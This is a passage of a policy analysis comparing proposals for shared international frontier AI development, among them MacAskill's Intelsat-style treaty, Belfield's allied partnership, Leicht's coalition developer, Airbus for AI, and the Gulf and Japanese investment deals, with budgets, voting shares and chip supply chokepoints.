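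MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Leaving aside the 10 percent of shares that nobody pays for, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion if the project spent that much, or just under $19 billion each if they split it equally. Each would get about $1.9 billion from every $100 billion of distributed profit, however much AI its own people used. Their shares would therefore be a bet on the industry's profits, whereas an Intelsat share mostly was not.

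Members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 calculations outside the project without its approval. They would also have to show that any such model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do its development. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing". Besides their shares, they would get cheap but restricted use of the models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all this, and members would cut them out of AI-related trade.

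The ban makes the shares more valuable, because the project would have no competitors at the frontier. But smaller members, such as Japan or Germany, could no longer support a frontier developer at home as a fallback in case the joint project disappointed them.

Finally, MacAskill wants to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI. Half the computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two thirds of those countries.

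### What 52 percent decides

Most decisions would need only a simple majority. Every other shareholder could vote together and still lose by 52 to 48.

Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes, so the United States would need 14.7 percentage points more than its own share. The other eight founders would have 15 points in total. If all eight voted with the United States, a decision would pass with a third of a point to spare. If one with an average share of 1.9 points refused, the United States would need votes from countries that had bought or received shares later.

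At least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would also have to agree, so any four could block a major decision. On this reading, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so with only about 7.5 percent of the shares between them.

But the figure of 14.7 is based on all shares, including some that carry no vote. Companies can't vote, and MacAskill doesn't settle whether countries outside the project can. The American position changes a great deal if only voting shares are counted.

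| Shares that count | Total | US part | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Members' shares, after governments buy all 23 points on sale | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All governments' shares, after companies buy all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares, before any sale | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases the United States has two thirds of the vote share by itself, and only the requirement for six founders restrains it. MacAskill includes that requirement in his summary of the plan, but his draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Taken literally, the draft could let the United States decide everything alone. This would be easy to fix in negotiation, and the smaller founders should probably care more about fixing it than about getting another point or two of equity.

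The list of major decisions includes which company builds AGI, what limits to place on the AI's values, when to release a model or its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. It doesn't include budgets or the price of access, both of which needed some allied votes under the 1964 agreement. So the United States could set prices low to help American businesses, and the other owners would have to accept smaller profits.

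The balance is also less likely to shift over time than it was in Intelsat, whose permanent rules reduced the American share as other countries used more satellite capacity, whereas under MacAskill's proposal the United States would keep its 52 percent however much AI other countries bought. The founders would have to agree on new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but the United States might need its partners much less by then. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States would be less willing to give up influence if it expected its lead to grow.

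### Belfield's partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a looser project, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". It would bring together the American government, its democratic allies (including Taiwan) and the leading AI and chip companies, and grow in five phases.

1. **Agreement.** The governments choose partners, commit money and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since companies will already have claimed the current one.
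2. **Pilot.** The partnership builds a computing cluster in the United States and trains a frontier model. People in member countries either use it over the internet or get it from a licensed local organisation that holds the weights.
3. **Growth.** If the pilot goes well, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster and a better model. They can start small and stop, whereas MacAskill's founders would settle their shares in a treaty at the beginning.
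4. **Absorbing other projects.** Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a while. Private developers then have to join it or make do with smaller models. This leads to much the same monopoly as MacAskill's ban, but without making other training illegal.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** China stays outside because of the risk of theft. The partnership shares some of its risk assessments with China and might let inspectors in, to show that it isn't preparing a surprise attack.

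Belfield considers several voting systems and thinks the United States would probably reject them all, because it could lose a vote or end up in deadlock. It would most likely decide by itself after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could complain, or leave and take their money and chip supplies with them. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and others. Partners who paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries, while the United States kept first access to the aircraft. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

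This looks worse than MacAskill's offer, because allies get no votes and Belfield doesn't promise them a fixed share of the profits. It could be better for access, because under one version of the pilot, a licensed company or agency in each member country would have the weights and could keep running the model if the American service stopped. That protection depends on the chips. Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop without regular approval from another party, and if that party were the American government, having the weights at home would help very little.

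### Would the United States share again?

MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States committed itself to an international satellite system before consulting other countries, and without much pressure from them. It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. The government also hoped to win over developing countries before they turned communist. If the government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own system, mainly for rich countries.

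Money was not an important reason, since COMSAT's share sale alone had raised almost the full estimated cost of the system. MacAskill puts cost-sharing first among the benefits for the United States today, and a trillion-dollar training run would make it more attractive. But the $150 billion from the other founders would be about a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026, so American companies don't seem to need the help yet.

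The political reasons have a rough modern equivalent in the rivalry with China, since the United States might want other countries to depend on American AI rather than Chinese AI. But selling them access could serve that purpose without giving them votes. The American government also put security ahead of influence abroad when it temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

There was also a practical reason. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so other countries had to build stations or let Americans build them. They also had a say over radio frequencies. An American AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet without such help. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and foreign researchers. This is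 a good reply for now, but they acknowledge that it would be weaker if the United States built up its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI.

MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make, such as refusing to supply chipmaking equipment or supplying China instead. He accepts that these are far from anything governments would do today, but expects them to become more plausible if leaders believe AGI is close. He adds that the threats needn't be very credible, because the project would require the United States to give up so little. That is probably right, but the requirement is small because the project would give partners little control.

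American officials would also have a harder job at home than in the 1960s, when the government had paid for much of the satellite research and controlled every American launcher. Today private companies own the AI models and most of the chips, and under either plan they would lose their independence in frontier development. MacAskill hopes to win them over with contracts to carry out training runs three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Belfield thinks a partnership in which companies still make money would meet less resistance than nationalisation.

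Intelsat shows that a project like this can start quickly. The members had signed two years after the 1962 law, and five years later the satellites covered the world in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The talks went quickly partly because the founding group was small, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone postponed the hardest questions. But Europe also couldn't build a rival system, so it had to take the best terms on offer. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that stronger allies might hold out for better terms, which would benefit those allies but could take years.

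### Keeping the technology secure

Intelsat's contractors had to disclose inventions and data from their work, and any member could use them in the satellite system without paying royalties. Intelsat's agreement made an exception for rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. Armed forces also built separate satellites for secret communications.

AGI would be much harder to divide this way, because the same model might help doctors find a drug and help an army plan a cyberattack. As with a CERN for AGI, spies could steal it, and every new member would give them more officials, engineers and buildings to target. This risk may be the best reason to doubt that the United States would accept a joint project.

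MacAskill and Hadshar's main answer is to keep the inner group small, which might mean including only the Five Eyes countries, or giving a few founders full access to the technology and other members less. That would lower the risk, but most countries would then be buying a share of the profits and a small vote, and would learn very little about how to build AI. They add that spreading some of the technology could be good because it would prevent too much power from concentrating, as long as the project held back the most dangerous parts. MacAskill also expects outside countries to have less reason to steal the technology or race to build their own if they receive shares and access.

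His plan for dividing the weights could protect against spies as well as an American takeover. If unlocking the weights requires six of the nine parts, a spy who gets into one ministry can't unlock them. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the computers ordinarily need the weights in usable form, and half of those computers would be outside the United States.

Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States and put American security agencies in charge of them. Staff might need background checks and permission to travel, and might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield thinks such rules would slow research and drive some people away, but notes that in 2024 no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign states. American officials would also remember that Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the atomic bomb,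 passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. But some of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding allies would not have kept the bomb secret.

Putting everything in the United States would make the AI easier to guard, but allies would have nothing on their own soil to bargain with if Washington shut them out. MacAskill proposes foreign data centres and kill switches to give them that leverage, but he hasn't settled who could use the switches. If any founder could use them alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project. If six founders had to agree, the United States and three friendly governments could keep it running even if the other five wanted to stop it.

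## A developer owned by a coalition of other countries

In every scheme described so far, the United States keeps legal authority over the developer, a majority of the votes, or both. Some writers conclude that other countries can end their dependence only by owning a frontier developer themselves.

Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) makes this argument in the most detail. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote it days after the US government's June order cut off Anthropic's best models. He assumes that the best AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage over anyone with second-best AI, and that the American government has become too unpredictable for its allies to rely on. If both are true, a country must either own a frontier system or accept whatever terms the owners set.

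The first assumption needs defending because American developers lead by only months. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on careers and global problems, Leicht grants that a few months matter little if a factory needs two years to make use of a discovery. But if AI speeds up research and manufacturing, the country that starts earlier gets its test results earlier and can begin the next round sooner, so its lead grows. Europeans might still get richer, but they would find it increasingly hard to refuse American demands.

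Leicht expects some people to read his essay as a plan and others to read it as proof that the plan is absurd. He doesn't think countries will carry it out, and for now he would rather they bargain for access to American models. But he thinks governments that talk about sovereign AI should know what it would cost.

### The coalition and its company

No middle power alone could pay for the project or withstand American pressure. Leicht's ideal coalition is the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, with Taiwan if possible. The EU has the largest economy, Britain and Canada have researchers, Japan and South Korea supply chipmakers, and Australia and Canada have good sites for data centres.

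He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because each still hopes to do better by dealing with Washington directly. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access, on slightly worse terms than members and without full voting rights.

The coalition would own a company organised like an American AI developer, since no other structure has produced frontier models. About seven founders would run the company. It would buy teams and technology from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but drop their brands and management. Leicht thinks top researchers would otherwise see it as a continuation of companies that had fallen behind, and would not join.

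Governments would stay out of the technical work. Each would appoint a "czar", an official of roughly ministerial rank with a staff of AI policy specialists, who would explain to the company what the government requires and to the government what the company needs. Leicht doesn't say how members would divide the votes, or who could overrule the founders if they wanted to release a model that some members thought dangerous.

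National treasuries would provide most of the money, because private investors in these countries could not fund a project of this size, and in return the public would own the company. Members would commit their money irrevocably on the first day, and any member that left early would forfeit its stake. If the company succeeded, governments could later sell part of the company to private investors.

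Suppose a country contributes $60 billion of the developer's $500 billion budget and receives 12 percent of the shares. If the developer is eventually worth $1 trillion, the country's stake is worth $120 billion. The country could sell a third of its stake for $40 billion and keep the rest.

### The budget

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His separate estimates add up to roughly that.

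| Item | US$ billion | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | A guess, based on what one major American developer plans to build |
| Energy | 13 | A guess: 3 for running costs, 10 for grids and power stations |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | 25 | A guess, informed by what Anthropic pays to rent a large cluster |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 | About half the sector, at close to current valuations |
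| Staff | 65 | Reported pay at Meta, with a breakdown that Leicht calls speculation |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | A guess, for the first 18 months |
| Political support | 80 | A guess, with past crisis spending as a comparison |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

The first line is more than half of the total, so an error there would matter most. It would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their equivalent, at $92,000 to $100,000 each including the data centres. Leicht says he isn't an expert on chips or data centres and could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident the figure is the right order of magnitude.

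Some of the smaller budget items contain errors, though these are small next to the cost of the chips. The parts of the $65 billion staff budget add up to only $62.5 billion. They include $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at Leicht's figure of $5 million to $8 million a year each, four years would cost only $3 billion to $4.8 billion. The $3 billion energy budget looks low, because the data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. Running 5 gigawatts for a year takes about 44 million megawatt-hours, so at $68 per megawatt-hour the budget would cover only one year.

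The $80 billion for political support would fund electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people who lose out from the project. Leicht calls it, in effect, a package of bribes. It is the second-largest item and probably the hardest to estimate, since it depends on how voters react to a technology many of them may dislike.

The budget also covers only the early years. Leicht assumes that the company will need less compute than an American rival at first because it will have few customers. If it succeeds, it will need more chips to serve more customers, and he expects governments to keep subsidising it. He told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, bringing the total to about $600 billion by December 2026.

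The EU, Canada and Australia have a combined population of about 520 million, so the original $500 billion comes to roughly $960 per person. Rich countries have borrowed on this scale in emergencies, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend considerably more than $500 billion in 2026 alone.

### Two cheaper proposals

Two papers had already proposed a shared developer in 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computing, but not enough of them to keep up with the frontier alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining existing national projects into a "Public AI Company".

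| | Leicht | Blueprint | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The EU, Canada and Australia, then others | Bridge powers, with no list | Ten named countries and others, starting with two to four laboratories |
| Money | About $500 billion over four years | No total, but tens of billions for infrastructure | About $150,000 of computing for a first product, with no total |
| Openness | Sells its models, with no plan to publish the weights | The founders decide | Starts with existing open models and seeks open-source allies |
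| Aims at the frontier? | Yes, at full scale | Yes, through selected research bets | Yes, but later |

The case for pooling money is strongest for training. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so five countries that split a $5 billion training run equally pay $1 billion each. Sharing saves much less on running the model, because that cost rises with the number of users.

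Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the most expensive computing cluster $20.6 billion, though they warn that the method is unreliable. Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is about 14 times the cost of that cluster. Much of the difference arises because a developer also needs compute for experiments, failed attempts and the AI agents that now do much of its programming.

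The Blueprint proposes that its partnership spend more cleverly by looking for new methods that need less compute, as DeepSeek and Mistral did when they came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht replies that a rich American developer would probably find any such method first, and that DeepSeek's famously low cost figure covered only the final training run.

Events since November 2025 mostly support Leicht's argument about cost. The Blueprint cited an expectation that American spending on AI infrastructure would exceed $300 billion in 2025. Four companies alone now expect to invest more than twice that in 2026, though not all of it in AI. The Blueprint also relied on Europe having five very large data centres, or "gigafactories", by 2027, but the EU was still inviting companies to bid for the contracts in July 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

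The Blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them. Many leading researchers therefore have some tie to a possible member, but the figure doesn't measure how many would move, since it would include someone who left France for California twenty years ago. To recruit staff, Leicht would offer the founders hundreds of millions of dollars each and senior researchers tens of millions, partly because former employees of American developers bring unpublished techniques with them.

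The Blueprint and Leicht also disagree about how useful a partnership would be if it failed to reach the frontier. The Blueprint says the members would still end up with better researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht agrees that a weaker developer would have some uses, but says it would not solve the problem that justified the expense.

*Airbus for AI* proposes the easiest first step. Ten people would spend three months building a product from existing open models, to see whether the laboratories could cooperate and whether anyone wanted the result. The company would later do the expensive early training centrally, and national companies would adapt the models and run them at home, much as national airlines fly planes they didn't build. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* said in September 2025 that the team was "actively incubating the idea". The experiment would cost $150,000 and be worth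 trying, but its success would be little evidence that the company could build a leading frontier model, which Tan and colleagues estimate would cost $2 billion, more than 13,000 times as much.

### How Airbus worked

France and Germany started Airbus in the late 1960s because no European manufacturer could match Boeing alone. Governments lent the manufacturers much of the money to develop each aircraft. The manufacturers repaid the loans from sales, so taxpayers bore part of the loss if an aircraft sold badly.

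Airbus was a consortium of aircraft manufacturers, some of them state-owned, so governments did not own it directly. From 1979 until it became an ordinary company in 2001, the French and German partners held just under 38 percent each, the British partner 20 percent and the Spanish partner about 4 percent. The partners also divided the work. For example, Britain made the wings. Leicht would have the public own the company itself, so governments would take more of the risk but could also gain more.

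Some of this history is encouraging. The first Airbus had American engines, which shows that a consortium can compete with American companies while buying essential parts from them. Airbus also survived the withdrawal of a founding country. The British government left in 1969, before the first aircraft had flown, but a British manufacturer kept making the wings, and Britain rejoined ten years later.

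But Airbus took about thirty years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries. It could take that long because airlines use the same model of aircraft for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Tan and colleagues also point out that airliners had only a few customers, many of them close to governments, which made it easier for states to guarantee orders. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and even in France, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in 2025.

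The United States also retaliated against Airbus subsidies, putting tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, including wine and cheese, in 2019. A rival to America's AI companies could expect at least as much retaliation.

### Chips, chokepoints and coding agents

A coalition that owned its own developer would still depend on the United States for chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede this in their notes, and Leicht's 3 million chips would come from Nvidia. This dependence is milder than relying on American models. If chip exports stopped, the developer's existing data centres would keep working and it would fall behind over months or years, whereas a country can lose access to a foreign model immediately. But the developer would have little protection until it had bought many chips.

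Leicht thinks a government that restricts its best AI models would probably also restrict chip sales to a foreign project trying to match them. American officials have hesitated to cut off chip sales to China partly because a ban might push Chinese companies to make better chips themselves. They have less reason to worry about that with Europe, so they could conceivably sell chips to China while refusing them to allies.

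He hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the sales, since it doesn't want to rely on a few American customers. He also thinks Washington might not take the project seriously enough to stop it until many of the chips had arrived. The coalition would then have to persuade treasuries and researchers that the project would succeed while hoping that American officials didn't believe it.

If the United States blocked chip sales, the coalition would threaten to use its own chokepoints, a threat Leicht calls the "coercion shield". The Netherlands could restrict exports of lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. Other members could withhold materials, and South Korea could withhold memory chips if it joined. Nvidia needs all of these, so the threat would give it a strong reason to lobby against a ban. The coalition would ask only that the United States keep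 selling it chips, which is much easier to grant than a share of control over American AI.

The threat has several weaknesses:

- **It is weakest in the coalition most likely to form.** Without Japan and South Korea, the members would have ASML and some other European suppliers, but far less control over memory and materials.
- **It works slowly.** Chipmakers already own many ASML machines and could keep using them for some time, although they would need spare parts and servicing.
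- **It would hurt the coalition too.** TSMC uses the same machines to make the Nvidia chips that the project wants to buy.
- **The United States could hit back.** ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California. Washington could also impose tariffs, share less intelligence or reduce its help for Ukraine, and Leicht admits that no AI policy can prevent this.

The coalition's threat to use its chokepoints might still deter an American ban on sales in the first year or two, when American officials would lose little by letting the sales continue. The threat would be less reliable once the project was close to the frontier, because they would have more reason to stop it. Even if the threat worked, the coalition would give up the chance to use the same chokepoints to bargain for access to American models.

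The project would also need American software, because AI agents do much of the programming at frontier developers and the best agents are American. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its top models for building rival ones. He hopes another company would sign a large contract with the coalition before the US government objected. If that failed, the engineers could build better agents from Chinese open models, but they would work more slowly and fall further behind in the meantime.

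### Why a member might leave

The United States could undermine the project by persuading enough members to leave. It could offer one country large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht names Britain as an obvious target. Elections could also lead members to leave, because a new government might not want to keep paying for its predecessor's project.

The rule against withdrawing money would help the project survive a member's departure, but it gives the member less reason to stay than it might seem. Once the country in the earlier example has paid its $60 billion, it can't get the money back whether it stays or leaves. By leaving, it would lose only the future value of its shares and its access to the models. If it thinks the company has a 20 percent chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its 12 percent stake is worth $24 billion on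 average. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the stake is worth only $6 billion, and a good American offer could easily exceed that.

The penalty is therefore smallest when the project is in trouble and most needs its members to stay. A stronger rule would also take away something a departing member could use immediately, such as chips in a data centre in another member country. But the more a country could lose by leaving, the less willing it would be to join.

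Even loyal members would not be fully independent. If the company were based in France, its models would be under French law, and Canada would have to trust France not to restrict them in a crisis. Leicht proposes spreading the company across several cities, which would give more members some physical control. He does not propose giving every member a copy of the weights, though that would do more to guarantee members' access.

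### Whether being a few months behind is good enough

Many people would prefer a cheaper developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, often called a fast follower. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this can mean two different kinds of company. One does all its own research but a little more slowly, so it costs almost as much as a frontier developer and never has the best product to sell. The other costs far less because it copies what works for the leaders, partly by training on their models' answers. But it can copy only what it can see, and Leicht expects American developers to keep more of their best work private.

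He concludes that a fast follower is either inadequate or unnecessary. If the United States withholds its best models, the follower can't see what to copy, and second-best AI won't protect anyone. If the United States keeps selling its best models, other countries can buy them.

The Blueprint accepts that open or copied models may be good enough for many businesses, since some open models were only about three months behind the leading ones in certain abilities when it was written. But licences can forbid military use, and security agencies may stop companies from publishing the weights of more dangerous models. Leading developers can also pay for their next model out of profits, while a developer that follows them needs continual subsidies and its customers work with less capable AI.

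Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* is more doubtful that leaders can stay ahead. The essay cites EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner but needed rescuing by 1980 because it had spent all its revenue from the invention on keeping its lead. Google did stay ahead in search, because each search helped it improve the results. AI developers may find this harder, since much of the useful data stays on their business customers' servers and contracts usually forbid the developers from training on it.

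Leicht's argument also leaves out the cases in between. The United States might withhold its best models for a few months, or only from some industries, or American companies might raise their prices sharply. A hospital could get through such a period with a six-month-old model, and having that alternative would limit what American companies could charge. Leicht concedes that developers behind the frontier slightly weaken American leverage and are useful where the best models aren't needed, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

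Whether a follower is good enough depends on the use. It would probably be adequate for most office work and public services, as long as the frontier premium stays small. It would be a poor defence against an attacker with a much better model, which could find software weaknesses that the follower's model had missed. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Leicht expects, the follower will fall further behind and be good enough for fewer uses.

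A follower could still end up in a fight with Washington. If it published its weights, American companies would have only a few months to profit from each advance before a free alternative appeared. American officials would also worry that terrorists and hostile states could get each new capability just as quickly.

### What governments had funded by December 2026

No coalition has funded anything like Leicht's project. The nearest equivalent is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The states will contribute public computing time, and private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries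 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than 1 billion euros and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

The laboratory would have 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 0.4 percent of the number Leicht wants. At the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues assume, the time is worth $150 million a year. Even if this is in addition to the initial funding, the total is only about $2 billion over five years.

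EFAI, a non-profit, will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, rather than try to copy American developers at full scale. Its approach resembles the Blueprint's selective bets, but with much less money for training large models. Leicht considers such research worthwhile but a long shot, because nobody knows whether it will produce a method that can compete.

Europe is spending more on related projects. The EU hopes to raise 30 billion euros for gigafactories and has offered 10 billion of that. The seven sites would have at least 100,000 chips each, or 700,000 in total, a little under a quarter of Leicht's figure. But only about 1 billion euros had been committed when bidding opened in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Nineteen EU countries also plan to direct more than 10 billion euros to industrial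 AI, according to Krempl (2026) in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*.

Canada has invested in a developer without other governments sharing the cost or control. In October 2026 it announced a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere, a domestic company that promised to stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). Cohere concentrates on models for businesses and governments (AFP, 2026, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*).

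These European and Canadian sums total about $50 billion, or a tenth of Leicht's original budget, including the private money the EU hopes to attract. They would go to many companies, data centres and laboratories, whereas Leicht's plan depends on giving a single developer enough chips to catch up.

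## Trading capital for chips, data centres and access

A country with money, land or cheap energy can trade them for things it can use directly, such as chips, a data centre on its own soil or a contract that reserves computing time. Shares in an American frontier developer, by contrast, bring income without access, and no group of governments has paid for a frontier developer. The argument for trading is that money buys more when it comes with something scarce. American AI companies can find other shareholders fairly easily but have more trouble finding electricity, so a government that offers both money and electricity can ask for more in return.

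The imaginary fund in the earlier example spent $20 billion on shares. At the prices in Leicht's budget, the same money would pay for a little over 200,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to house them. The country could use the chips to run an open-weight model for its hospitals and banks, even if every American developer stopped serving the country. But chips lose most of their value within several years, while shares may keep rising. The country would also need the US government's permission to buy the best chips.

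### What the Gulf states promised and received

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have made the best-known trades of this kind. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in AI, chips, energy and manufacturing in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Only part of each sum would go to AI.

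The UAE and the United States announced their main deal when President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. It also promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home.

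The largest project is a 5-gigawatt set of data centres led by G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. At full capacity, the data centres could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

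Chip licences came more slowly than the announcements. Press reports in May 2025 described a plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Six months later, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised far fewer, allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

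If each chip uses as much power as Leicht's budget assumes, 35,000 chips need about 60 to 70 megawatts, so G42's licence covered a little over 1 percent of the chips needed to fill the planned 5 gigawatts. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the licences as important mainly for the precedent they set. In July 2026 the United States went much further and removed the licence requirement for a list of approved users in the UAE.

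Construction has started to catch up. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that a G42 company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was preparing them for use. That is 4 percent of the planned capacity. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the same developer was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

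| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Investment promised in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later almost $1 trillion |
| Data centres planned at home | 5 gigawatts | More than 6 gigawatts |
| Chips licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Licence-free chips from July 2026 | For approved users | Not covered by this rule |
| Progress by December 2026 | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished but not yet in regular use | Humain said in September that work was on schedule |

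The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah described the Saudi plans in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), and reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. That is less than 1 percent of the about $300 billion that the planned 6 gigawatts would cost at Leicht's prices. Saudi Arabia is therefore seeking foreign money for its own data centres while promising to send far larger sums to the United States.

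It is harder to tell how much the Gulf states have actually invested. The July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. But that figure doesn't separate new money from what the UAE already owned, so it doesn't show progress towards the $1.4 trillion. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. This could hurt the UAE, because a later American government would find it easier to withdraw a concession that seemed to have gained the United States nothing.

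War has also disrupted the plans. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region had not fully recovered by September. The Straits Times reported that the UAE would probably spread later phases across the country and was considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going as planned. Keeping all its computing at home may be dangerous for a country with a hostile neighbour.

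### Who may use the chips

The July rule names three groups that can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

Any buyer not on the list, such as an Emirati bank that wanted its own chips, would have to apply for a licence, though it could presumably rent computing from a listed company. The Commerce Department said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the state-owned investor in Stargate.

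The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again. The government agencies and the eight American companies face no such deadline.

In July, G42 was already considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Such a sale would give Americans a stake in the UAE's main AI company, an odd result for a country trying to get a stake in American AI. If G42 became American, it could probably buy chips more easily, but it would also be easier for the US government to give it orders.

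### Japan's investment pact

Japan's agreement gives the investor much less control over its money. In a memorandum signed with the United States in September 2025, Japan promised $550 billion for projects there by January 2029. The eligible sectors include chips, energy, AI and quantum computing. As with the Gulf pledges, the figure doesn't show how much Japan has paid.

The US president chooses the projects, on the advice of a committee that the commerce secretary chairs. That committee has to consult a second committee that includes Japanese members, but they have no veto. Japan then has at least 45 working days to provide the money. It can refuse, though the United States may respond by raising tariffs on Japanese goods.

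The United States and Japan divide a project's available cash equally until total payments reach an agreed amount. After that, the United States takes 90 percent. Suppose Japan provides all $10 billion for a power station that supplies data centres, and the agreed amount is $22 billion. Japan gets $11 billion of that, a profit of $1 billion. It then receives only $100 million of every further $1 billion. An ordinary investor who had supplied all the capital would keep the full $1 billion, before tax.

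In exchange, Japan mainly got lower tariffs. It had less need to bargain for chips because the United States was not enforcing a licence requirement on chip exports to Japan. Gulf funds choose their own American investments and, when they buy ordinary shares, earn as much per share as other investors. Their terms look much better than Japan's, perhaps because the Gulf states were offering money and energy for a new project while Japan was trying to avoid higher tariffs.

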